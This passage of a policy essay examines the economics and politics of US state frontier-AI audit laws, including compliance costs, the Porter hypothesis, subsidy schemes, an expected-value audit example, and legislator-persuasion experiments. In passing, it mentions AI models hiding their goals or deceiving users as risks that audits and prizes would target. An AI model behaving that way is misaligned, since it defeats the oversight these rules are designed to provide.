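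Advocates seldom mention that a law that is cheap because developers already do what it requires may not change much. It would mainly stop them from quietly dropping a precaution when a competitor gets ahead. That could matter a great deal, but it depends on enforcement, and the penalties are small. New York's amended law cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's limit is $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in revenue might decide that dropping a promised precaution was worth the fine.

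### Delay, incumbents and differing state laws

Delay is a stronger objection to safety rules than paperwork, because it can cost developers far more. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion in its first year, holding it back for two weeks could cost the developer around $38 million, more than twenty times The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost. This objection applies mainly to rules that require approval before release, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require it.

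Early rules can also focus on the wrong things. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that the 2021 first draft of the EU AI Act ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models. They also worry that rules can block research that would make a technology safer. A limit on model size, for instance, would be harmful if larger models turned out to be easier to control. They would rather make companies liable for harm afterwards, and keep advance restrictions for specific dangers that regulators can foresee and prevent. An advocate of capability testing can answer that AI help with making biological weapons is such a danger, and that no company could pay for the damage from the worst catastrophes.

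Another worry is that regulation protects large companies from small ones. Fixed costs are a greater burden for small firms, and the GDPR seems to have had this effect. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a study of 61 countries in which companies with heavy exposure to EU markets lost an average of 8% of their profits after the law took effect. Small technology companies lost more, while big IT service providers had no significant decline.

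Frontier AI laws mostly avoid imposing compliance costs on small companies by exempting them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use other developers' models, or build products on them, are not frontier developers under New York's law. But a young company that trains a very large model still has to publish a transparency report, however little it earns. Large developers might later lobby to lower the revenue threshold so that smaller rivals face the same costs.

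Differing state laws are a nuisance for businesses, though less so for frontier developers than it first appears. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* complained that New York defined the models it covered partly by training cost and that a Michigan bill ignored computing power. New York has since moved close to California's definitions, but other differences remain. For most safety incidents, California allows 15 days to report, while the Illinois bill allowed 72 hours. A developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours everywhere. It couldn't do this if one state required something that another prohibited, and the burden will grow if many more states pass their own versions. The objection supports having one national law but doesn't help decide how strict that law should be.

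### What economists know about regulation and innovation

Some advocates go further and say that safety rules make companies more innovative and even more profitable. They are borrowing, often unknowingly, from the business economist Michael Porter, who argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules often help a country's companies compete. He reasoned that pollution is a sign of waste, and that a company under pressure to pollute less will find better ways of working.

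Ambec and colleagues separate three versions of this idea. The weak version is that well-designed rules lead companies to innovate. The strong version is that this innovation more than covers the cost of the rules. The narrow version is that flexible rules, which set a goal and let companies choose how to reach it, encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a method.

The obvious objection to the strong version is that a company doesn't need a law to make it do something profitable. Porter's defenders answer that managers put off changes that cost money now and pay off later. Companies may also avoid research that competitors could copy, so a rule that makes them all invest could leave them all better off. This second answer could apply to AI, since a developer that publishes a good safety technique can't stop its rivals from using it.

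Research on environmental rules mostly supports the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, which holds that regulation spurs innovation. One early study found that when the cost of controlling pollution rose by 1%, companies' research spending rose by 0.15%. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers and also found that environmental rules increased green innovation.

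The strong version has less support. Ambec and colleagues describe a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries, in which stricter rules led to more environmental innovation. That innovation improved business performance, but not enough to offset the cost of the rules. A study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec was more encouraging. Productivity fell in the first year after rules became stricter, but gains in the third and fourth years more than made up for the loss. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications and found that the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common for regions and countries than for single companies, which is consistent with some firms losing while others gain.

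Based on these results, an advocate can tell an official that well-designed rules often do no measurable harm to competitiveness, but can't promise that they will make companies richer. Even the first claim is less certain for AI. Porter's argument was about rules that are both strict and flexible. Environmental rules can be both, because regulators can measure emissions, set a strict limit and let each company decide how to meet it. Today's frontier AI laws are flexible, since each developer writes its own safety framework, but they set no comparable limit. Meyers and de Streel warn that rules which are too weak can impose costs without changing what companies do.

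The best evidence that regulation can reduce innovation comes from France, where companies face extra requirements when they reach 50 employees, including a works council with a minimum budget, a health and safety committee and a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that fewer companies just below that threshold were innovating than one would expect from their size. When demand grew in their export markets, these companies also responded with less innovation than other companies did, apparently because they didn't want to grow past 49 employees. Using a model of the economy, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

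The 5.7% comes from a study of labour law, so it can't be applied to AI safety rules. How companies behave near the threshold is more relevant, because frontier laws have thresholds too. A developer might train a model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations to stay outside the law. The costs also matter for a company just over the revenue threshold. If it earns $500 million and keeps a tenth of that as profit, complying would take about 1.7% of its first-year profit under Rinehart's highest estimate, at $300 an hour. At ten times the revenue, the share would be 0.17%. French companies can't outgrow their burden in this way, because the works council's budget rises with the payroll. An AI company also seems unlikely to turn down rapid growth to avoid an audit.

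Whether regulation discourages breakthroughs seems to depend on the rule. In France, regulation reduced only small improvements. Companies that expected a major breakthrough went ahead because the gain was large enough to justify crossing the regulatory threshold. That is reassuring for frontier rules, but companies seem to have reacted to the GDPR in the opposite way, moving from radical new products towards small improvements. Nobody has yet measured the effect of frontier laws.

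Comparisons between whole economies are even less informative. Critics of regulation contrast America's technology giants with Europe's lack of them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, disputes that strict digital rules caused the difference, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen note that Europe also has less venture capital and a market split between many legal systems. The contrast therefore can't show how much the rules contributed.

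### Paying for safety instead of requiring it

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, suggests a way around the argument about cost. What he calls "catalytic regulation" rewards companies for safety instead of punishing them for the lack of it. He proposes four kinds of reward:

- A tax credit for safety research would make it cheaper for developers. Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases and led to hundreds of new drugs.
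- A credit for customers, perhaps 10% of what they spend, would make certified AI services cheaper than uncertified ones. It would apply to foreign models too, so it could influence developers that American law doesn't reach.
- Government purchasing could give priority to companies with a good safety record, along with faster security clearances and access to government data.
- Prizes and public rankings would bring prestige. Arbel suggests a presidential medal for about three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety methods.

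Arbel argues that money can change what a company does even if the company is already rich. He writes that OpenAI once promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but gave the team only 1% to 2%. A tax credit might be enough to persuade a research director to assign the next chips to safety work.

These measures suit officials' economic aims better than mandates do. Lawmakers don't have to vote to restrict an American company, and those who believe in the race with China can support the measures without worrying about losing the lead. But a tax credit costs the government revenue, and some of it will pay for research that companies would have done anyway. Prestige may also be less effective than it appears in Arbel's examples. He notes that workplaces in a federal safety recognition scheme have injury rates about half the industry average, but safe workplaces are the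 most likely to apply.

The hardest problem is deciding what counts as safety research. A tax office can tell whether a disease is rare by counting patients, but it has no similar test for AI safety research. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, even if no one has worked on safety.

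Arbel argues that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would make no sense for them to set up elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. But a company could divert the subsidy simply by relabeling its existing work. A developer that spends $1 billion on research and relabels $200 million of it as safety work would receive $40 million from a 20% credit without changing anything it does. Arbel and a co-author have designed checks to prevent this, but someone would have to audit the company's claims. The credit for customers would also need auditors, because it depends on certifying properties such as a model's resistance to deceiving its users, which nobody can yet measure well. The incentives would therefore require much of the same expertise as the mandates they are supposed to make unnecessary.

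Prizes and purchasing rules are less vulnerable to this problem. A prize for a specific result, such as a method that reliably detects when a model is hiding its goals, pays nothing for relabelled work, as long as the judges can recognise success. A government department can write specific requirements into a contract, such as how the developer must protect its model weights, and refuse to buy if the developer doesn't meet them. Neither would influence a developer that doesn't want the prize or the contract, and Arbel accepts that incentives alone may not bring every company up to a high standard.

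## Why is an indirect benefit hard to argue for?

Much of the benefit of an audit rule depends on the auditor doing the work properly and finding the flaw, and on the developer acting on the finding. This is true whether an advocate appeals to safety, security or competitiveness. An official can agree that AI is dangerous and still doubt that all these steps will happen. Some of that doubt is reasonable, but advocates also face obstacles that have little to do with whether the rule works.

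### An example with made-up numbers

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a dangerous flaw in a frontier model causes a $100 billion loss. That is an average loss of $2 billion a year over many years. Suppose also that a new rule requires audits, which cost developers $50 million a year in total. The table shows what an advocate and a sceptic might each believe about the audits. These figures and the probabilities in the table are hypothetical.

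| | Advocate | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors do the work properly | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| A proper audit finds a dangerous flaw, if there is one | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The finding changes the release | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Share of the risk removed | 27% | 3.4% |
| Benefit per year | $540 million | $67.5 million |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | $10.80 | $1.35 |

The share of the risk removed is the product of the three probabilities, because each step helps only if the ones before it succeed. The sceptic has halved each probability, so the benefit falls to an eighth of the advocate's figure, or $67.5 million. That is still slightly more than the rule costs, but the sceptic may also doubt the 2% and the $100 billion. Cutting all five of the advocate's figures by 40% reduces the benefit to $42 million, which is less than the cost. None of those cuts looks extreme on its own; the yearly chance of disaster,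 for example, only falls from 2% to 1.2%.

Even smaller doubts can lead a listener to reject the argument if the listener asks only whether it is probably true. Three steps that each seem 79% likely have only a 49% chance of all being true. The advocate's own figures also fail this test, because they imply that the audit would probably not stop the disaster. The rule can still be worth nearly eleven times its cost because the loss is so large. An advocate who promises that audits will keep people safe encourages listeners to ask whether the audit will probably work, when they should compare its expected benefit with its cost.

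Some long arguments do have to be almost certainly true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that a model can't give attackers meaningful help with cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion would require 99.3% confidence in each component, which they thought would be very hard to achieve. A developer that releases a model because of such an argument could cause a catastrophe if the argument is wrong. If the audit rule turns out to be useless, the country's main loss is $50 million a year, so officials can accept much weaker evidence for it.

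The calculation also leaves things out, some of which favour the rule. A company that expects an audit may fix a flaw before the auditor arrives, so the rule can help even if the audit finds nothing. Money is a poor measure of the worst outcomes, because a country that can rebuild after $100 billion of damage may never recover from losing control of an AI system.

The estimate also omits factors that count against the rule. An auditor may raise a false alarm and delay a harmless model. The 0.6 is an average across developers, but a company careless enough to build a dangerous model may also be the most likely to ignore its auditor. If such companies act on only 20% of findings, the rule removes 9% of the risk and is worth $180 million.

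The 2% figure has the least evidence behind it, because there are no past AI catastrophes to base it on. If the true chance were 0.2%, the benefit would be $54 million, barely more than the cost. An advocate would therefore be unwise to put "$540 million" in a brief. The calculation is more useful for working out which doubt matters most to a particular official.

### Nobody sees the disaster that didn't happen

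By the advocate's figures, audits reduce the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1.46%. Over a four-year term, the chance falls from 7.8% to 5.7%. In about 98 out of 100 terms, an official would see the same result with or without the rule, usually no disaster. In the other two, the rule would prevent a disaster, but nobody would know that it had.

The best-known evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect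 on the vote.

Yet preparedness seems to have been the better use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7.37 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The margin of error for the single cycle is wide, from about $1.60 to $13, but even the low figure is more than a dollar. Extra projects might achieve less than the average one. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

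Healy and Malhotra found little support for the idea that voters are short-sighted. The results were similar when they looked only at spending in the year before the election. Voters also gave no reward for preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term, so the problem wasn't simply that a later president got the credit. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Voters may have been rewarding the payment rather than the relief effort, and an audit rule pays them nothing directly.

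*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do value prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and only 20% wanted the opposite. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Respondents also judged an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention won the governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief.

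People may not vote the way they answer questions about an imaginary governor, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state ballot measures. Voters approved nine of the 11 referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures put to them in general elections since 1990, or 82%, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects. Eleven referendums are too few to show that prevention is more popular than other causes, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster. But the results suggest that voters do care about prevention.

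Both studies can be right if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. People in the survey learned what the governor had spent, and voters can read on a ballot paper what they are paying for. In an ordinary election, few people know whether the president paid for a flood barrier. Gilens and colleagues cite research that found state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If so, officials may not bother to publicise their work on prevention, and voters then can't reward it.

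This is fairly good news for advocates of AI rules, since publicity is easier to change than people's values. An official who votes for audits could announce each year what the auditors found. But voters may be less willing to pay for protection against an AI disaster than against a flood, because they have never seen an AI disaster.

Short terms of office add to the problem. Members of the Illinois House serve for two years, so those who passed the audit requirement in 2026 had to face an election before the first audits, which are due in 2028. Citizens discount delayed benefits too, but *Why do citizens discount the future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) attributes this largely to uncertainty about the long term. Jacobs and Matthews write on the political science website Good Authority that people are uncertain because long-range forecasts are less reliable and a later government may break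 the promise. In their experiment, participants who were told that a reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping" cared less about the delay, or not at all. Advocates can't make the benefits of audits arrive sooner, but they can explain what would stop a later government from abandoning them.

### A few companies pay and everyone benefits

In the made-up example, the $540 million benefit comes to about $1.60 a year for each American. If eight developers share the cost, each pays $6.25 million. A developer can hire a lobbyist for a fraction of that sum, but nobody will visit a legislator's office for $1.60 a year. Each citizen can also leave the campaigning to others and still get the benefit.

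The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about groups in general in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* explains how later scholars applied it to pollution. Millions of people each gain a little from clean air, while a few well-organised companies pay for it, so the argument predicts that environmental groups will hardly exist and environmental laws will rarely pass.

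The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated on a few people or spread over many. When a few benefit and everyone pays, as with river and harbour projects, he called this client politics. The beneficiaries lobby hard, and nobody else notices the cost. An audit rule does the reverse, concentrating costs on a few and spreading benefits over many. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics because passing such a rule usually takes a skilled campaigner. The Stanford handout *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* gives closing loopholes as an example.

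Environmental laws did pass, and Melnick gives much of the credit to campaigners of this kind. Ralph Nader, a consumer advocate, labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer rather than trying to organise millions of consumers. Journalists and rival candidates spread the labels. Environmental groups copied him by publishing a "Dirty Dozen" list of the legislators with the worst records. Most voters paid little attention to air pollution rules, but legislators knew that someone could change that. After Nader had done so a few times, the threat was often enough to sway legislators.

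It also helped that campaigners could promise cleaner air for millions and say that the car industry, a few companies that had caused the smog, would cover the cost. An advocate of audits can likewise point out that a handful of very rich companies would pay the fees.

Companies don't always oppose such rules, either. Melnick notes that firms which already comply may want stricter enforcement against those that don't. Some even profit from the rules, as American makers of ozone-damaging chemicals expected to when they endorsed the treaty restricting those chemicals. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, so the companies facing its concentrated costs were not united against it.

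But the environmental precedent also shows a weakness in the case for audits. Greg Wetstone, a lawyer at an environmental group, said that his side won when the media paid attention and lost when an issue was highly technical or settled in private. Audit standards are technical and easy to settle in private. Melnick adds that getting publicity often involved exaggerating risks and hiding costs. That would be a poor way to win the trust of an official who will deal with the same advocate again next year.

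Passing the law may not be enough. In 1955, another political scientist, Marver Bernstein, described how agencies lose their drive once the public stops watching, and come to prefer good relations with the companies they regulate. Environmental reformers had read this kind of work, so they wrote strict deadlines into their laws and gave citizens the right to sue. Those provisions kept up the pressure after public attention had moved on. In an audit law, they would make companies less likely to come to treat the audit as a formality.

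### Reports help only if someone acts on them

Unlike a flood barrier, which holds back water directly, an audit, an incident report or a capability test prevents harm only if the information it produces changes what someone does. In the example, if the chance that a finding changes the release drops from 0.6 to zero, even an excellent audit could prevent harm only through its deterrent effect, which wouldn't last long once companies realised that nobody acted on the reports.

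Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) explain in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that to use safety reports, a government body must be able to understand them and keep them secret where necessary. It also needs the money and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. They say governments will have to build up these capacities, which will take time and talent. An official may therefore support reporting in principle but doubt that anyone in the state government could understand the reports, a sensible objection that praising transparency doesn't answer.

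Information can also be useful to people outside government. Kolt and colleagues expect other developers to learn from reported failures, including "near misses" in which no harm occurred. They also expect careless companies to improve once outsiders can check their claims. Both can happen without a well-staffed agency, provided that the people who would use the reports can see them. A rival developer may learn nothing useful from a summary that leaves out everything commercially sensitive.

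### The steps a listener is missing

Some listeners doubt a step in the argument, while others can't see how the rule connects to the danger at all. People who work on AI safety call this gap inferential distance, meaning the number of steps between what the listener already accepts and what the speaker wants to prove. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people routinely underestimate this distance. They go back one step in their explanation when they need to go back two or more, and the listener decides that the speaker is crazy.

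Yudkowsky attributes this to our evolution in small bands of hunter-gatherers, where everyone had the same background knowledge and nobody needed a long explanation. He advises speakers to start from something the audience already accepts, and not to treat an argument as decisive before the audience can see why it is. The evolutionary explanation is speculative, but the advice doesn't depend on it.

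The argument for the audit rule depends on a step that insiders easily forget to explain. Most people assume that a company knows what its own software can do, because its engineers wrote it. To them, paying an outsider to find out sounds like bureaucracy. The audit starts to make sense only when they learn that developers train a model on huge amounts of data instead of writing its abilities line by line, so even the developers have to test it to find out what it can do. García Martínez makes this point with the phrase "AI is grown, not built."

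Many officials need that explanation. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the British parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. She also found that they needed to be able to put an argument in their own words, because colleagues and constituents would ask why they supported the campaign. Some held reassuring assumptions that they mentioned only when she asked, such as that a company's board would stop anything too dangerous.

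An indirect benefit has more steps to explain, which takes more time and gives the listener more to doubt. An advocate with one page can't include every step, so it helps to find out which one a particular official is missing. Someone who has run a hospital may already understand why outside inspectors find things that staff overlook, but know nothing about how developers train models.

### What an advocate can do

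One remedy is to name a specific threat and an official whose job is to deal with it. In most governments, nobody is responsible for "catastrophic risk", but someone is responsible for protecting the power grid from attack. That official has a reason to care about a benefit that is otherwise spread over everyone. However, a specific threat is only part of the total risk, so the advocate has to claim a smaller benefit. If attacks on the grid made up a quarter of the expected loss in the example, the advocate could claim only $135 million of the $540 million. That is still more than the audits cost, and an official is more likely to believe it.

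A real incident can be even more convincing, but the advocate should check that the rule would have covered the company involved and that an auditor would have looked at what went wrong. Lawsuits over teenagers who died after talking to chatbots don't meet these conditions if the proposed rule is an audit of catastrophic risk. A better example is OpenAI's failure, according to Arbel, to deliver most of the computing power it had promised its safety team. An auditor who compares promises with practice would notice that, provided the promise was in the framework the auditor had to check. This example is less dramatic because nobody died, but audits are designed to find this kind of failure.

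Advocates can also point to results that officials can measure before any disaster. For example, a legislature could ask how many broken commitments auditors find each year and how quickly companies correct them. Natural disasters are common enough to count directly. In Healy and Malhotra's data, 95% of counties had at least one damaging event in the three years before an election. But an AI catastrophe with a 2% yearly chance would happen about once in 50 years without the rule and once in 68 years with it, so nobody could judge the rule by waiting to see whether catastrophes became less frequent.

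If an audit report lists no broken commitments, the company may be careful or the auditor may be lazy. To tell the difference, a regulator could plant known faults in a test version of the company's records and measure how many the auditors find.

Comparing the rule to insurance helps answer the complaint that the money is wasted if nothing happens. Homeowners don't feel cheated when they pay for insurance and never have a fire. In proportion, the example's audit fees would come to $200 a year on a $400,000 house. But an audit, unlike insurance, pays nothing after a catastrophe, so it is more like paying an inspector to check the wiring. An official who takes the comparison literally might also decide to make developers buy insurance instead, which would be a different policy. The plainer saying that an ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure may work just as well. Several of the people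 Gilens and colleagues surveyed used it, or something like it, without prompting.

The argument from early information is useful with officials who haven't made up their minds about AI. They don't have to believe that a catastrophe is likely, only that they would act differently if they knew it was. They can leave the law alone or relax it if the audits find nothing worrying, and if the audits find a problem, they learn about it while they can still respond. Early knowledge is worth most when a mistake can't be undone. For example, a developer can't get a model's weights back once thieves have copied them. The argument won't persuade someone certain that AI is harmless, and it is weak if the government has nobody who can act on what it learns.

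Sometimes the best way to strengthen the argument is to change the proposed rule. If the law let a regulator order companies to fix what auditors find, the chance that a finding changes the release might rise from 0.6 to 0.9. The benefit in the example would then rise from $540 million to $810 million, and the official would have one less step to doubt. Companies would probably oppose this version more strongly, though, which might lose the advocate some votes.

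An indirect benefit is also easier to argue for when the rule could produce it in more than one way. Barrett and colleagues suggest that confidence in a claim might be easier to reach when several different arguments support it, since one can fail without undermining the others. For example, audits can reduce risk because auditors find flaws or because companies take more care when they expect an inspection. If each had an independent 27% chance of stopping a given disaster, the chance that at least one would stop it would be 47%. In practice they aren't fully independent, because a careless auditor would miss flaws and also give companies little reason to take more care.

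### A weak pitch, rewritten

Suppose a state is considering a copy of the Illinois audit requirement, and an advocate has a minute with the chair of the legislature's energy committee. A weak pitch might go like this:

> Frontier AI poses catastrophic risks to society. Independent audits would make the industry more transparent and accountable and build a culture of safety. We urge you to support this bill so that AI benefits everyone.

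The chair may agree with every word and still have no reason to do anything. Here is a stronger version:

> Your committee is responsible for keeping the power on. Anthropic built an AI model so good at breaking into computer systems that it kept the model from the public. Developers don't know what a model can do until they test it, so it matters whether they test it properly and guard it well. The biggest developers have promised to do both, but no law in this state makes them let an outsider check. This bill requires a yearly outside audit, only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The audit will show you which companies are breaking their promises while there is still time to act. It can't prove that a model is safe, and it won't stop an attacker who uses someone else's model. We'd also like the attorney general to be able to order companies to fix what the auditor finds.

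The new version starts with a duty the chair already has and a threat to it. It adds the missing step about testing in one sentence and specifies who would pay. Its main claim is also smaller, namely that the chair will find out about broken promises. That depends mostly on the auditor being competent, whereas the weak pitch's claim of a safer society depends on every step in the chain. The request about the attorney general addresses the objection that nobody would act on the reports.

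The rewrite is more than three times as long as the original, and it would need changing for a legislator on the health committee. It also omits loss of control, although the Illinois audit covers that risk too. A chair who supports the bill only to protect the grid might agree to drop the loss-of-control part in exchange for a few more votes.

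## What do experiments show about persuading officials?

An experiment could test whether the rewritten pitch to the energy committee's chair works better than the weak one. Researchers would randomly split a group of officials in half, give each half a different version, and compare how many in each backed the bill. Random assignment matters because advocates usually brief officials they expect to be friendly, many of whom would have backed the bill anyway.

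Nobody seems to have published an experiment on persuading officials about a rule for frontier models. Researchers have run one large experiment on AI with American legislators, several with officials on other subjects, and some on AI with the public. We can learn more from these about how to get officials' attention, and whom they listen to, than about which argument persuades them.

### An email to 7,300 offices

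Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, ran the experiment on AI in late 2021. They worked with an AI think tank to email invitations to a webinar on AI policy to more than 7,300 state legislative offices, almost every one in the country. The survey that 129 legislators answered was a follow-up to this experiment.

Each office received one of six versions. Two told a story about AI, two offered expert information with fact sheets, and two gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Within each pair, one version emphasised economic and international competition and the other emphasised ethical and social effects. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

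Schiff and Schiff then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the background email, stories increased this engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. The economic and ethical versions did equally well among both Republicans and Democrats.

The percentages are relative increases, so they can make the effects seem larger than they are. If 50 of every 1,000 offices responded to the background email, about 67 would respond to a story and 64 to expert information. The difference between stories and expert information is too small to be a reason for an advocate to choose one over the other, and Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective.

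A click also shows only that the email got someone's attention. A staffer might read about the wrongful arrest and conclude that the solution is better police software rather than a new state law. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone came to support a bill, and neither frame was about catastrophic risk.

Still, an office will apparently open an email about a wrongful arrest as readily as an economic one, even though the federal strategy documents mostly gave economic and geopolitical reasons for acting on AI. This suggests that advocates don't have to start with growth or China to get an office's attention.

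Offices in well-staffed legislatures engaged more, although poorly staffed ones probably need the information more. Offices in states that had not yet passed any law on AI also engaged more, which is a reason to expect weaker effects today. The experiment took place about a year before ChatGPT came out, when the email may have been the only one about AI that an office received that month. States now pass many AI laws every year, so fewer offices are new to the subject, and many more people write to them about it.

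### Fifteen minutes with a legislator

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, came closer to measuring persuasion. In *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, a 2022 Niskanen Center podcast episode, he describes an experiment he ran in 2015 as a doctoral student, while he was an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of an unnamed southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, picked four at random for each legislator, and met about 75 legislators. A meeting took about 15 minutes, and each bill had a one-page research report.

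Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, found that briefing legislators on a bill made them 60% more likely to cosponsor it, which means publicly adding their names to it. Legislators usually cosponsored fewer than one in ten of these bills, so the increase was about five percentage points, or one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators he briefed on a bill.

One of the bills concerned students training to be military officers. They had to take extra courses, which used up the credits that their state scholarship covered, so the money ran out a semester or two before they graduated. The bill exempted those courses from the cap. A legislator who likes both soldiers and students still can't judge such a bill without knowing that the cap exists and what it would cost to lift it. (It cost too much, and the bill failed.)

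This fits what Zelizer (2018) concluded from three experiments in *Legislating while Learning*. Information increased support mostly by making legislators less uncertain, and it had the most influence on bills that already suited their ideology. A briefing on frontier AI audits might therefore be most persuasive to an official who already worries about AI but doesn't know what an auditor would do. It would probably be less persuasive to one who dislikes regulation.

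Veterans' bills are also an easy case, because few politicians want to be seen opposing veterans and the parties don't have a long-standing quarrel about them. By contrast, a legislator who hears an argument for AI audits may soon hear a developer argue against them.

A briefing can affect legislators who don't receive it. In this legislature, pairs of members shared an outer room where their assistants sat and talked. Zelizer repeated the briefings in 2016 and used both years' results to measure the effect on the office mates of the members he had briefed. It was about 60% as large as the direct effect. If that held for an audit bill, 20 briefings would produce one cosponsor directly and 0.6 more among office mates, though Zelizer expects less spillover on contested issues, where legislators already have better information.

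Research on Congress supports the same conclusion. On the same podcast, the political scientist Christian Fong described his study of members who joined a committee in the middle of a session, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session on the committee's issues. They already agreed 73% of the time, which left little room for an increase. The study gives advocates a reason to approach committee members first, although it wasn't a randomised experiment.

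### The same facts from a lobbyist

Advocates for AI rules usually come from outside the legislature. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether outsiders can persuade legislators with the same kind of information. In the southern state in 2016, two people presented identical material on veterans' bills in person, each to different legislators. One was the caucus staffer from the year before, apparently Zelizer himself. The other was a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature and hosted a public-access television show on which he interviewed its members.

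Three more experiments took place in a northeastern state with a full-time, well-paid legislature. Two professional lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research on student aid or building grants and asked them to tweet their support. The table shows how often legislators publicly supported a proposal, which meant cosponsoring it in the southern state and tweeting support for it in the northeastern one.

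| Who provided the information | How | Support without it | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucus staffer, 2016 | In person | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Citizen advocate, 2016 | In person | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | Email | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | Email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Trade association president, 2018 | Email | 0% | 0% |

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than an advocate or lobbyist. They may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table because, by chance, two bills that legislators liked anyway came up unusually often in the staffer's briefings. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimate the staffer's effect at 4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to +10 points. The advocate's adjusted effect was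 −1.2 points, with a plausible range of about −5 to +3.

Those ranges overlap too much for the experiment alone to show that the messenger mattered. It does make it unlikely that the advocate's effect was as large as the five points from the 2015 briefings. The case for the staffer therefore depends mostly on that earlier experiment.

The northeastern results are even weaker evidence. Hardly anyone tweeted under any conditions, and in 2018 nobody did. In the first two of these experiments, the comparison group also got an email asking for a tweet, but without the research report, so those experiments measured the effect of adding the report, not the effect of contact with a lobbyist. The proposals were also nearly finished, and Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when someone is deciding whether to write a bill or what to put in it.

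In one experiment, Yan found that a phone call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In another, Grose and colleagues found that lobbyists could change a legislator's public position by talking to the legislator's staff, but only if they took the staffer to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol building.

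These findings give advocates of AI rules a reason to look for messengers whom officials already consult, such as a committee's own staff or a scientist on a fellowship in a member's office. They also favor bringing a draft to a possible sponsor early instead of emailing every member the week before a vote. No experiment on AI directly supports either suggestion.

### News from the district

Legislators seem to respond to the people who elect them. In 2008, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session. They gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

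Coppock's *Information Spillovers* (2016) corrected his earlier analysis, which had concluded that the survey results also influenced legislators who hadn't received them. A coding error had treated all legislators as equally close in ideology. With the error fixed, there wasn't enough evidence that the results had influenced those other legislators. Coppock was looking for influence between like-minded members across a whole legislature, while in Zelizer's case the information only had to pass between people in the same room, so the two results don't really conflict.

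Contact from constituents works too. *Call Your Legislator*, an experiment in Michigan, compared legislators whom constituents had contacted about a specific bill with legislators whom they hadn't contacted, and found a substantial effect on votes.

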